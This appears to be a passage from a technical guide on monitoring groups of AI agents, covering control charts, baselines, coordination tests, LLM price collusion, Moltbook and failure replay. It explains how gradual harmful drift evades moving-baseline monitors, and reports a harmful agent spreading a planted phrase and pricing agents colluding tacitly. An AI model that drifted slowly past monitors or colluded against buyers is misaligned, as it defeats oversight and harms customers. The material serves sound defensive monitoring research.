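The fixed baseline came from steps 100 to 300. As the agents learned, the group's readings drifted below the lower limit and set off repeated false alarms. The moving baseline used the latest 200 steps, so its band followed the drift and most readings stayed inside it.

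In some tests, a harmful agent began giving a planted phrase instead of real answers, and other agents stored the phrase and repeated it. The sudden change caused several alarms in a row, and the other agents' accuracy dropped sharply before partly recovering. The gradual change mostly stayed inside the moving band, while accuracy slowly fell and settled at a lower level.

Hundreds of runs with a language model would have cost too much, so the repeated tests used a simple program instead. The program returns the right answer if it is in the agent's memory and "I don't know" if it isn't. When the program retrieves the planted phrase for a question, it repeats the phrase 80% of the time, about the rate Helm and colleagues had seen with the language model. Accuracy over time was nearly identical with the program and with the language model.

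In the larger simulations, the monitor questioned a panel of at most 100 agents. In five of the configurations, the planted phrase reached more than half of the ordinary agents, yet the chart raised no more alarms than in matching runs without harmful agents. In some other configurations, where fewer questions were in circulation, alarms were 1.4 to 1.8 times as frequent as in the matching runs. That difference is statistically clear, but an operator would find it hard to use because a real system has no matching run to compare against.

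The experiments show that a chart of this kind can miss gradual harm, but they give little indication of how often it would. A strong language model might detect that an answer is absurd or contradicts another, but the stand-in program cannot, and GPT-4o mini is not a strong model. All the agents in each test also worked the same way, whereas deployed groups often mix models and roles.

The tests also did not try live monitoring. Helm and colleagues calculated the positions from all the time steps together, so each point on the chart depended partly on what happened later. A live version would have to fix the map first and then place new readings on it. Helm and colleagues suggest ways to do this but did not test them. All of these methods rely on a reference period, and any harmful behaviour during it would distort the map.

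### Fixed and moving baselines

A fixed baseline shows how far the group's behaviour has moved since the reference period. That includes welcome changes, such as learning a new travel policy, which the readings alone don't distinguish from unwelcome ones. A moving baseline shows only how much the group differs from its recent past, so many small changes can add up to a large one without triggering an alarm.

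An alarm based on a moving baseline also soon stops reacting to a sudden change. Suppose the baseline consists of the latest 200 readings, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the group's average reading jumps to 4. With *k* = 3, the next reading will probably set off the alarm. After 20 more readings, the new values make up a tenth of the baseline and have raised its mean to 0.4 and its standard deviation to about 1.56. The upper limit is now about 5.1, so roughly six out of seven new readings fall inside the band. The alarm has mostly stopped, although the group has not gone back to its earlier behaviour. Freezing the baseline from the first alarm until somebody has explained the change prevents this.

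Freezing does not help if no alarm goes off. Helm and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a harmful change can be so gradual that a chart with a moving baseline raises almost no more alarms than normal. One assumption is that readings are independent when nothing is wrong. They acknowledge that this was not true of their own simulations, but expect the result to hold more generally. They also conjecture, but have not proved, that no monitor of any kind can both accept all legitimate learning and detect all harmful drift. They do not prove that a fixed baseline detects all harmful drift either, and it would miss a change that stays inside the fixed band or does not show up in the questions.

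Yu and colleagues found the same difficulty in earlier work on ordinary networks. One of the monitors they compared, which used a moving window of 20 steps, performed poorly even when every member of the network began communicating more, because changes it did not detect immediately became part of its baseline.

Advice on which baseline to use differs by field. NIST's handbook, written for manufacturing, warns that frequent changes to the limits make a chart useless. It recommends changing them only for a good reason, such as a major change in the process or at least 30 more readings with no known change. *An overview and perspective on social network monitoring* (2016) generally prefers moving windows because networks evolve. Agents also need to change to stay up to date, unlike factory parts, which are meant to be identical.

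The two baselines can run on the same readings. The moving baseline can trigger immediate alarms about sudden changes, while people review the fixed baseline on set dates to check whether they can explain the total change since it began. They should start a new fixed baseline only once they can explain that change, and keep the old one so that several small resets don't hide a large change.

Another chart, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), adds up small deviations instead of judging each reading separately. NIST's handbook recommends it for shifts of up to two standard deviations. It has the same basic weakness when used with a moving baseline, but Helm and colleagues suggest that running both charts might leave fewer ways to escape notice.

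Testing agents on questions with known, unchanging answers partly avoids the trade-off. Legitimate learning should not make agents worse at answering these questions, so comparing their accuracy to a fixed baseline should cause few false alarms. In the test with gradual harm, accuracy fell while the chart raised few alarms. This approach doesn't work for questions whose right answers change, unless somebody keeps the answer key up to date.

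### When a simpler monitor is enough

Many collective problems show up in simple counts, which take less work than questioning every agent and are easier to explain to whoever receives the alarm.

| Monitor | Enough when the concern is | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per hour | Loops, repeated retries and floods of requests | Different content at the usual volume |
| New agents per hour | Agents that start too many others, or outside agents arriving in large numbers | Changes among existing agents |
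| Interaction graph | New links, one agent becoming a hub, or separate teams merging | Different content over the usual links |
| Answers to fixed questions | Changes in what agents take to be true or say they would do | Anything the questions don't cover |

Message volume is probably the best measure to start with. Tracking it might well have revealed the harmful message that kept circulating among six agents in Microsoft's test on its internal network. If a group averages 100 messages an hour and they arrive independently, the standard deviation is 10, and a band of three standard deviations either side of the average (*k* = 3) runs from 70 to 130. Messages between agents tend to come in bursts, so the standard deviation should come from the logs, with separate baselines for busy and quiet hours.

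New agents may start too rarely for the usual formula to be accurate. If an average of 0.8 start per hour, the upper limit for *k* = 3 is 3.48, so four in one hour raise an alarm. This happens by chance about once in 110 hours, several times as often as it would under a normal distribution. The lower limit is zero, so the chart cannot detect a fall. A fixed cap, such as no more than ten sub-agents per task, is often better because it needs no baseline and can stop the eleventh agent from starting.

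Changes in the interaction graph take slightly more work to detect. Density is the share of possible links that are in use. If 30 of the 190 pairs among twenty agents exchange messages in an hour, the density is 0.16. Maximum degree is the number of links that the best-connected agent has. An agent that suddenly contacts everyone raises the maximum degree a lot but the density only a little.

Kodali, Sengupta and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Summary Statistics for Anomaly Detection in Temporally-Evolving Networks*, used simulated networks of 100 members to compare these measures with a scan statistic, a more complicated measure that searches for a burst of activity around any member. They set every monitor to a false-alarm rate of about 3%. In one test, 33 members communicated more for ten time steps. Density detected the change in 56% of runs, maximum degree in 60.5% and the scan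 statistic in 40.5%. With a different model of the network, density detected a similar change in every run and the scan statistic in 73%.

No measure was best for every change that Yu and colleagues simulated. The number of links worked well when everyone communicated more. When two teams merged into one, a chart that tracked communication within and between the teams separately clearly worked best. An organisation that wants to keep two groups of agents apart, such as those that propose payments and those that approve them, should therefore chart the messages between the groups as well as the total. The simulated networks represented general social contact, so the findings about which measure to use are more likely to apply to AI agents than the percentages are.

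### Finding the unusual agent or message

Other detectors search the interaction graph for a particular agent, message or sequence of messages that looks wrong. *SentinelAgent* (2025) checks all three and uses a language model to decide whether to intervene. Some methods, such as PREM, flag an agent that differs from those it communicates with. *SAIGuard* (2026) uses PREM as one of its baselines.

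What counts as normal depends on the task, since a message about refunds is ordinary in one conversation and strange in another. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) therefore compares each agent with the average of the current conversation rather than a fixed baseline. This makes sense for finding one bad agent among good ones. But if the whole group drifts together, no agent stands out from the average, so these detectors cannot replace a chart of the group's behaviour over time.

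The best comparison of such detectors so far is discouraging. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) had groups of agents solve puzzles arranged like an escape room. Each puzzle had a known solution, so a program could label each action as right or wrong. The study then tested 25 methods of detecting wrong actions, including methods based on interaction graphs and language models acting as judges. The methods depended heavily on labelled examples of past errors, which a new system won't have. They also did worst on some of the errors that matter most, such as those that began a chain of further errors.

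Checking only the final result would not have been enough either. Depending on the model, 7.7% to 30.4% of the wrong actions occurred in puzzles that the agents still solved. All the errors in choosing which puzzle to tackle next occurred in solved puzzles, perhaps because these errors affected the longer plan more than the current puzzle.

### Responding to an alarm

An alarm shows that something has changed, but it takes other evidence to tell whether the agents are coordinating. The first step is to check the logs, which should record known changes such as a model update, new instructions or a new agent. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds to this list changes in users' requests, in the documents that a system searches and in its safety rules. It also notes that a detected change may invalidate earlier calibration, which people may then have to suspend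 and redo.

A model update can change what is normal, even if the new model is better overall, so a baseline from the old model can be misleading. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, agents running on DeepSeek-R1 failed at picking out a clue more than half the time, while agents on the other four models failed less than 3% of the time. Yet DeepSeek-R1 was the only model that never chose the wrong puzzle to tackle next.

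When the organisation knows about an update in advance, it can first put the fixed questions to copies of the group running on the old and new models. The difference between the two sets of answers shows roughly how far the chart should jump when the live system switches. A much larger jump would suggest that something else has changed too, or that the new model behaves differently with the live system's memories and partners.

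## Telling coordination from coincidence

When several agents start acting alike, the common explanations are that one is influencing another, all are reacting to the same input, they run on the same model, or people told them to act that way. The behaviour alone rarely shows which explanation is right, so the investigator has to change something or compare the behaviour with a suitable baseline.

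| Explanation | Change that should end the pattern | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Influence between agents | Cut or delay the link | The agents may have another link, such as a shared file |
| Same input | Give the agents different inputs | The investigator may not know about every input |
| Same model | Move one agent to a different model | Different models also share many errors |
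| Human instructions | Remove the instructions | One person may run many agents under different names |

### Baselines, time lags and cut links

Suppose two trading agents at rival firms each sell a share on 90% of days with bad news and on 10% of other days. Over 1,000 days, 200 of them with bad news, each agent sells on 260 days. They both sell on about 170 days, compared with about 68 if their decisions were unrelated.

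The investigator can calculate the first of these figures from the records by using a shuffled baseline. This means pairing each day of one agent's record with a random day from the other's, counting the matches, and repeating the process many times to see how much the count varies by chance. Here, a count of 170 would be far outside that range. But shuffling all the days together also breaks the connection between each agent and the news, so either influence or a shared input could explain the extra matches.

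The solution is to shuffle only among days with the same news. The baseline is then 162 days with bad news and 8 without, which is exactly what the agents did, so influence between them isn't needed to explain the result.

This works only for recorded inputs. When there are too many inputs to list, the investigator can run copies of the agents on the logged inputs with no link between them. Any agreement between these copies must come from their inputs, models or instructions. Repeating the run with one copy on a different model shows roughly how much the shared model contributes to the agreement.

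Knowing what each agent could have copied also helps. *Distinguishing between Personal Preferences and Social Influence in Online Activity Feeds* (2016) studied this problem in people, since friends may love the same song because one saw the other's choice or because they have similar tastes. It focused on copying through feeds of friends' activity, and had to assume that each user saw an unfiltered feed with the newest items first. A log of what each agent read makes that assumption unnecessary.

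Influence takes time, so another method is to test for time-lagged dependence, which means that one agent's past actions help predict the other's next action beyond what the other's own past predicts. This test can mislead when the agents get the same input at different times. If one agent checks the news every minute and the other every ten minutes, the first will usually sell several minutes earlier and appear to lead the second.

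Changing the link provides stronger evidence. For example, the investigator could delay messages between the two agents by ten minutes on randomly chosen days. If the second agent is reacting to the messages, its sales should come ten minutes later on those days, and if it is reacting to the news, their timing shouldn't change. Cutting the link completely is simpler, but an agent may behave oddly simply because it suddenly receives no messages. If the pattern continues after the link is cut, it did not need that link, although the agents could still be communicating through an undiscovered channel.

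### Mutual information and synergy

Correlation works well when two things rise and fall together, but it can miss other kinds of dependence. Mutual information is more general. It measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

Here *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about *Y*, and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty that remains once *X* is known. The unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.

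For example, two agents might each choose one of two servers at random for a nightly backup. The backups succeed if the agents choose different servers and fail otherwise, so the outcome is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two choices.

| Agent A's server | Agent B's server | Backups succeed (1) or fail (0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are equally likely, so the outcome has 1 bit of uncertainty. Learning that agent A chose server 0 leaves success and failure equally likely, so A's choice alone provides 0 bits of information about the outcome, and the same is true of B's. The two choices together determine the outcome, so they provide 1 bit. A monitor that examines one agent at a time would not detect this relationship, however long it ran.

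Information that is available only from several sources together is called synergy. Information that each source provides separately is redundancy. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, recommend a method that divides the information two agents carry about an outcome into four parts:

total = redundancy + unique to A + unique to B + synergy

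They argue that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. This is a useful minimum requirement, but synergy does not show that agents influence each other. The backup agents choose independently, and the synergy comes entirely from the rule that combines their choices. To look for interaction, the investigator can examine what the agents' current states jointly reveal about their own later behaviour, rather than about the task outcome.

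The amount of synergy also depends on the definition of redundancy, because the data provide only three equations for the four parts. Suppose a payment goes through only if two agents both approve it, and each approves half the time at random. Together, their decisions carry 0.81 bits of information about whether the payment goes through, and each alone carries 0.31. One common definition takes the smaller individual amount as the redundancy, which leaves 0.50 bits of synergy. A different measure that Riedl and Rosas work through gives 0.31 bits of synergy for the same case. A synergy figure therefore means little unless the report names the measure used.

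The number of parts grows so fast with group size that the full calculation becomes impractical with six or more agents, so most analyses examine pairs. Pairwise analyses miss any pattern that needs three agents. For example, if the outcome is the exclusive-or of three agents' random choices, any two of the choices together carry 0 bits of information about it.

Small samples make mutual information look larger than it is. If two agents each toss a fair coin in every round, the mutual information between their current pair of results and their next pair is 0 bits, but with 20 rounds the simplest estimate will average roughly 0.3 bits. Shuffled data contain much the same bias, so subtracting the estimate from shuffled data removes most of it. Riedl and Rosas also advise testing the software on cases with known answers, including exclusive-or, before using it on real agents.

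### Riedl's guessing game

Riedl (2025) used these measures in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* to test whether agents that can't communicate still behave as more than a collection of individuals. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see one another's guesses or know how many agents are playing.

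Identical strategies usually fail. If the target is 205, ten identical agents will guess 25 each (a total of 250, too high), then 12 each (120, too low), and end up switching between 20 and 21, which give totals of 200 and 210. The group can reach 205 only if some agents guess higher than others.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three sets of instructions. The first explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second added a persona for each agent, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third used personas and told the agents to think about what others might guess. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three sets.

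One measure was the synergy between pairs of agents in predicting their next guesses. Another, which Riedl calls the practical criterion, compares the group with its members:

*S* = *I*(*V* now; *V* next) − sum over agents of *I*(*X* now; *V* next)

*V* is the group's error (its total minus the target), and *X* is one agent's guess, adjusted for the size of the target. A positive *S* means the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions do. A negative *S* is inconclusive, because information that all ten agents share is subtracted ten times. A third measure was how well three agents' guesses jointly predicted the group's next error.

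Riedl compared the results with two kinds of shuffled data. Swapping guesses between agents within a round keeps the total the same but removes any lasting roles. Rearranging short blocks of rounds, in the same way for every agent, removes longer patterns over time. But agents that respond independently to the same feedback also produce patterns over time, so they could beat the second baseline without coordinating. Riedl therefore added a stricter baseline of simulated agents that each follow a simple midpoint strategy.

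The table shows the main results. Every row except the first gives *p*-values. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

| Test | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Practical criterion | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.02 |
| Three agents predict the group's next error | 0.97 | 0.85 | <0.001 |
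| Pairwise synergy, guesses sorted into three levels, time trends removed | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.99 |
| The same, against simulated agents | >0.99 | 0.90 | 0.025 |

Riedl concludes that all the groups showed some emergence, but that only the agents told to think about others combined distinct roles with a shared goal. The evidence for emergence in all the groups is weaker than the small *p*-values suggest. On the practical criterion, only about 3.5% of individual groups had a *p*-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The finding depends on pooling hundreds of groups, none of which would be convincing alone. An organisation monitoring a single system can't pool results this way.

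The last two rows also conflict: the groups told to think about others were the only ones that showed no synergy with time trends removed, but the only ones that showed it against the simulated agents. Riedl prefers the stricter baseline and attributes the other result to sparse data. That's reasonable, but a *p*-value of 0.025 is modest support when there were so many versions of the test.

All agents in this game receive the same feedback, which is also the only way they can influence one another, since each agent's guess affects the total. One way to separate these two roles would be to give some agents recorded feedback from another group's game. They would still receive a common signal, but their guesses could no longer affect one another, so any remaining coordination would not come from interaction.

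Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better (*p* = 0.014). Three other models, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, gave broadly similar results, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept switching between too high and too low. Riedl acknowledges that all of these results come from one task.

### Tacit collusion between pricing agents

Coordination helps everyone in the guessing game, but coordination between sellers can harm buyers. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on this with language models, in which two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for its next turn. The agents could not exchange messages, and their instructions did not mention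 cooperation.

Each product cost 1 unit to make. The demand formula implies that two fully competitive firms would each charge about 1.47 and earn about 22 per period. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92 and earn about 34 from each.

Fish and colleagues tried two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both included an instruction to maximise long-run profit. The first repeated that instruction, and the second included a note that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to significantly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to profits close to a monopolist's. The agents given the first prompt already had the information that lower prices sell more, so the difference came from emphasis.

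High prices could simply mean that the agents were bad at competing. To look for retaliation, Fish and colleagues measured how each price depended on both firms' prices in the previous period. With the first prompt, an agent followed a rival's cut of 0.10 with a cut of about 0.01, and roughly half of any change in an agent's own price carried over to the next period. With the second prompt, the response to a rival's cut was only about 0.002 and was not clearly different from zero.

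Fish and colleagues describe this as consistent with rewards and punishments, a pattern economists associate with collusion. However, the average response looks too weak to deter undercutting. If a firm cut its price from 1.92 to 1.65 and kept it there, the estimates for the first prompt imply that its rival would eventually lower its own price to about 1.87. The firm that cut its price would then earn about 39 per period instead of 34. Larger cuts may provoke a stronger reaction than the estimates imply, or the agents may avoid undercutting because they expect retaliation that wouldn't come.

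An intervention by Fish and colleagues supports the second possibility. They reset the runs to early periods and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about either avoiding price wars or undercutting. Sentences about avoiding price wars raised prices by an average of 0.039 over 3,024 trials, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038 over 4,032 trials. The replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but that can't explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects. The agents' written concern about price wars therefore affects their prices slightly.

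This test shows that an agent's plans affect its own price, but not that one agent's price affects the other's. Researchers could test that directly with the same reset, by changing one agent's price for a single period and comparing what the other does next with what it did in the original run.

Both sellers in the main experiment used the same model and prompt, so some of their similarity could come from the shared model. In later checks, Fish and colleagues found that prices also stayed high when the firms used different pricing agents, when demand was noisy, and when the model was the much newer GPT-5.2. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also examines markets in which sellers use different language models.

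Collusion need not involve prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on a 2024 experiment in which language models chose how much to produce and, without communicating, divided up the markets by each specialising in certain goods. It also describes a 2026 study of "vertical tacit collusion", in which a platform and its sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents. A regulator who only compared the sellers with one another could miss this kind of collusion.

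These markets are much simpler than real ones. Fish and colleagues note that their environment omits many complexities and has one fixed length. Real sellers also have more ways to communicate. In a separate experiment by the company Andon Labs, agents that could send messages used them to collude.

### What price screens can detect

Competition authorities find markets that deserve investigation by using statistical screens for patterns that are more common under collusion, such as prices that hardly change when costs do, sudden price increases with no obvious cause, and market shares that stay fixed for years. In tenders, investigators look for losing bids that are suspiciously close together and rivals that seem to take turns winning.

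One common screen is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of prices divided by their average. If prices average $100 and their standard deviation falls from $10 to $2, the coefficient falls from 0.10 to 0.02. Cartels often keep prices stable because frequent changes are hard to coordinate and can look like cheating, so a low coefficient can be a sign of collusion. Stable costs can also produce a low coefficient. The screen may work less well for pricing agents because they can change prices often without arranging a meeting.

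High prices alone do not prove collusion, partly because competition between a few sellers can also produce them. In the market that Fish and colleagues simulated, fully competitive firms would charge 47% more than their costs. The researchers knew which prices were competitive because they had written the demand formula. In a real market, a competition authority has to estimate demand and costs, and an error in either can make competitive prices look collusive.

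Reid and colleagues use "collusion" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying intent, but cartel law in the United States and the European Union generally requires proof that firms made an agreement or acted in concert.

If collusion is rare, even a good screen flags mostly innocent markets. Suppose 100 of 10,000 markets are collusive, and a screen catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It will flag 80 collusive markets and 495 innocent ones. A flag is a reason to ask for the sellers' pricing software, instructions and logs, which can show whether the sellers respond to one another or to the same costs.

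Unlike a regulator who sees only prices, a marketplace could run an experiment in which it delays showing rivals' prices to randomly chosen groups of sellers. If fear of quick retaliation keeps prices high, undercutting should become more attractive and prices in those groups should fall. If they stay the same, costs or weak competition become more likely explanations.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Within days, its agents had apparently founded a religion called Crustafarianism, written manifestos against humanity and discussed a private language. News coverage treated this as spontaneous collective behaviour. The cause is hard to identify because the agents read one another's posts, saw the same feed, often ran on similar models and had human owners, and each of these four facts could plausibly explain what happened.

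People had many ways to influence what agents posted. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and a flaw let people post as any agent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners also influence posts indirectly, by writing the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. The site's instructions suggested topics too, such as how an agent had helped "your human".

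Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to try to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour. Most agents used software that woke them at set intervals of at least four hours to check the site. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post regularly, while a person's prompts would make its timing irregular. Li again used the coefficient of variation, now applied to the gaps between posts. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, and gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours give about 1.4. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

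The data covered 55,932 agents over two weeks, but only the 9,838 with at least five posts could be classified. Of these, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest as unclear. Li then traced six viral themes to the agents that first posted about them and found that none was clearly autonomous. Those that started the themes of consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency all posted at irregular intervals. Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

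The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. If 15.3% of authors are autonomous, six authors chosen at random will include no autonomous ones about 37% of the time. The lack of an autonomous originator is therefore consistent with chance.

The thresholds also misclassify some automated agents. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts each time with probability *q*. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − *q*). An agent that posts one time in four scores 0.87, which counts as unclear, even though no human has intervened. To count as autonomous, it would have to post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes.

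Other evidence confirms that irregular timing is a poor sign of human control. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 100 of the most active agents and found that 99 had irregular timing, even though many typically left less than a minute between their own actions, a pace much too fast for a person to sustain. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists ordinary reasons for irregularity, such as replies to mentions, limits on how often software may post, or an owner closing a laptop. It accepts that very regular timing shows automation, but not that irregular timing shows a human author.

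Li's main check used a security shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% of the authors who posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, which fits the idea that people were directing them. But Li contradicts this by also writing that agents with regular timing came back before human operators, citing a rise in the autonomous share to 47.9% over the following days. Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the reported start and end times are about 68 hours apart.

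The shutdown could also distort the timing measure. An agent that posted exactly every four hours before and after a 68-hour gap would score about 1.8 if the gap counted as one of its intervals, and would therefore appear human-influenced. Li had no agents whose status was known in advance, so the study could not check how often such mistakes occur. Neither promotional language nor the characteristics of owners' accounts were significantly associated with the timing categories. Li takes this to mean that the three measures capture different aspects of human influence, but the same result would also be expected if timing were a poor measure of it.

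Estimates of human control vary widely as a result. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) tried two methods on a different sample of Moltbook agents. The coefficient of variation, with the same threshold of 1.0, flagged 20.1% of the agents, while a test based on signs such as long daily breaks and little overnight posting flagged 8.8%.

Li's evidence of coordination is stronger for four accounts that produced about 32% of the comments collected in the first part of the study. Almost all of these comments came on one day, and when two of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Independent agents would be very unlikely to do this. A single operator running a script is a more natural explanation than agents deciding to cooperate. However, Li also found that the comments were unusually varied, which fits a single operator less well.

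The case for collective behaviour relies mostly on large-scale patterns. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents, and found many of the statistical regularities seen in human communities. But such regularities can have other causes. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) notes that "small-world" networks, in which short chains of contacts link most members, can arise in systems with no meaningful social life.

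More direct measures suggest that sustained interaction was rare. Li found that only about 1% of links between commenters were mutual, compared with 20% to 30% in typical human networks, and that 85.9% of first contacts happened when an agent commented on a new post in its feed. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) placed 93.5% of agents in a low-activity group. *Governance by Design* (2026) cites a 6.7% success rate on cooperative tasks and interprets it as detectable coordination, but not a robust ability to cooperate.

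None of these studies establishes how much of the content spread from agent to agent. Researchers could get a better baseline by running copies of the agents, with the same models and configuration files, on an empty feed. If the isolated copies wrote about consciousness as often as the agents on Moltbook did, interaction between agents would not be needed to explain the theme. If the copies wrote about it much less often, researchers could show them randomly chosen posts from the site and record which ones they picked up.

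## Working out what caused an outcome

Attribution means finding which agent, step or interaction caused a task to fail. The last visible error often only reveals an earlier one, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends looking for the earliest failure that the trace supports. A trace can suggest which step caused the failure, but testing this requires rerunning the task with that step changed.

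### Replaying a failed task

The investigator needs a complete trace and a clear test of success, such as whether the contractor in the Sydney example gets the right ticket. They read forward from the original request to find the first step that departs from the goal, perhaps by dropping a requirement, contradicting the evidence or adding something nobody asked for. In the Sydney booking, that step is the chatbot's handoff, which left out the departure airport and the cabin class.

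The first departure may not matter, because a later agent can correct it. The investigator therefore proposes a decisive step, one whose correction would turn the failure into a success. They test it by counterfactual replay, restoring the system to its state just before that step, replacing the step with a corrected one, and letting the agents continue on their own. They also replay from the same point with the original step, and repeat both versions because agents don't behave identically every time.

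Suppose the booking fails in 16 of 20 unchanged replays and in 3 of 20 replays with a complete handoff. The investigator should report that correcting the handoff cut the failure rate from 80% to 15%, a drop of 65 percentage points with a 95% margin of error of about 24 points. A single successful run with the corrected handoff is weak evidence that the correction works, since 4 of the 20 unchanged replays also succeeded.

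*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) applied this procedure to an agent doing back-office work for a simulated online shop. In one case, the agent handled a customer's late deliveries but sent an incomplete email. Replacing the email with a fuller one raised the number of successful replays from one of five to four or five, depending on which model wrote the replacement. Another model attributed the failure to the refund just before the email and proposed a different amount. All five replays with the new amount failed, although three of five succeeded with the original refund.

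Five replays are too few for a single incident. Even if the correction made no difference, a gap as large as one success against four could appear by chance up to about 11% of the time. Five were enough for Canale and Soulis because they averaged over many incidents.

The replacement step should also contain only the correction. Otherwise, a strong model could pass the agent a plan for the whole task, and the replay would succeed whether or not the original step was at fault. Canale and Soulis allowed one replacement action and deleted free-text explanations from it.

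Replays must run in a copy of the system that cannot make real payments or send real email, with the same model versions, files and memories as the original run. Even then, a replay can diverge from the recorded run. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), which replayed agents that operate a computer through its screen, attributes some of this divergence to interface timing. It allowed up to three attempts and excluded cases in which replay still failed. An investigator who does the same should report the number of exclusions, because failures that depend on timing may be the hardest to replay.

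### How often a correction rescues the task

Canale and Soulis had 13 models diagnose 62 failures that the agents tended to repeat on fresh attempts. The best, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over unchanged replays. No difference between models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Each agent worked alone, in an environment that the researchers could restore exactly, so replay may work less well for groups of agents in ordinary software.

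Results for groups vary widely. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) replayed 50 failed runs from each of seven combinations of multi-agent system and test, with and without corrections. A language model identified local errors and wrote the corrections. On a test of general knowledge, the MetaGPT system succeeded in 47.2% of corrected replays and 1% of unchanged ones. On a set of mathematics problems, another system succeeded in 49.4% of corrected replays, but also in 42.1% of unchanged ones. Without the unchanged replays, correction would have looked about equally effective in both cases. For a web research system, correction brought no clear benefit.

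Finding a mistake in a failed run is weak evidence that the mistake caused the failure. In the same study, at least one local error appeared in 75.2% of failed runs, but also in 54.3% of successful ones. Agents often corrected such errors or worked around them.

### Sorting failures into types

An organisation with hundreds of failed runs cannot replay them all, so it helps to sort them by kind of failure first. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies seven multi-agent frameworks and provides the best-known scheme for this. The latest version covers 1,642 traces and has 14 kinds of failure in three categories. Faults in the system's design, such as agents that repeat finished steps, account for 44% of the failures. Misalignment between agents, such as proceeding with an unclear request instead of asking, accounts for 32%, and poor checking of the work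 accounts for 24%.

Human experts applied the scheme consistently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), but on only 15 traces. A language model labelled the full collection, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77.

These labels describe what went wrong but don't show that it caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same scheme to its own agents and found that, with one model, steps were repeated in more than half of the successful runs and more than half of the failed ones. Some repetition may be a normal part of exploring a problem.

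The categories also depend on the systems that produced the traces. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that some of the 14 kinds, such as an unexpected reset of a shared conversation, cannot arise when each agent keeps its own context. It therefore makes sense for an organisation to start with its own traces, and it may not need many. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) built a scheme from 3,211 failed runs, then checked how much of it smaller samples would have produced. Fifty runs were enough to find all 11 middle-level categories and 81% of the 26 most detailed ones, but finding 99% of the detailed ones took 2,000 runs.

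### Naming the agent and the step automatically

Reading traces takes so long that researchers have tried to automate attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, the dataset that most later work uses. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and three experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure. If correcting any of several steps would have rescued the run, the earliest counts as the responsible one. The experts spent about 84 hours on the labels, or 27 minutes per failure.

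Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using GPT-4o to find the agent and step responsible for a failure. The model either read the whole log at once, judged one step at a time, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for identifying the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, while judging one step at a time was best for identifying the step, with 14.2%.

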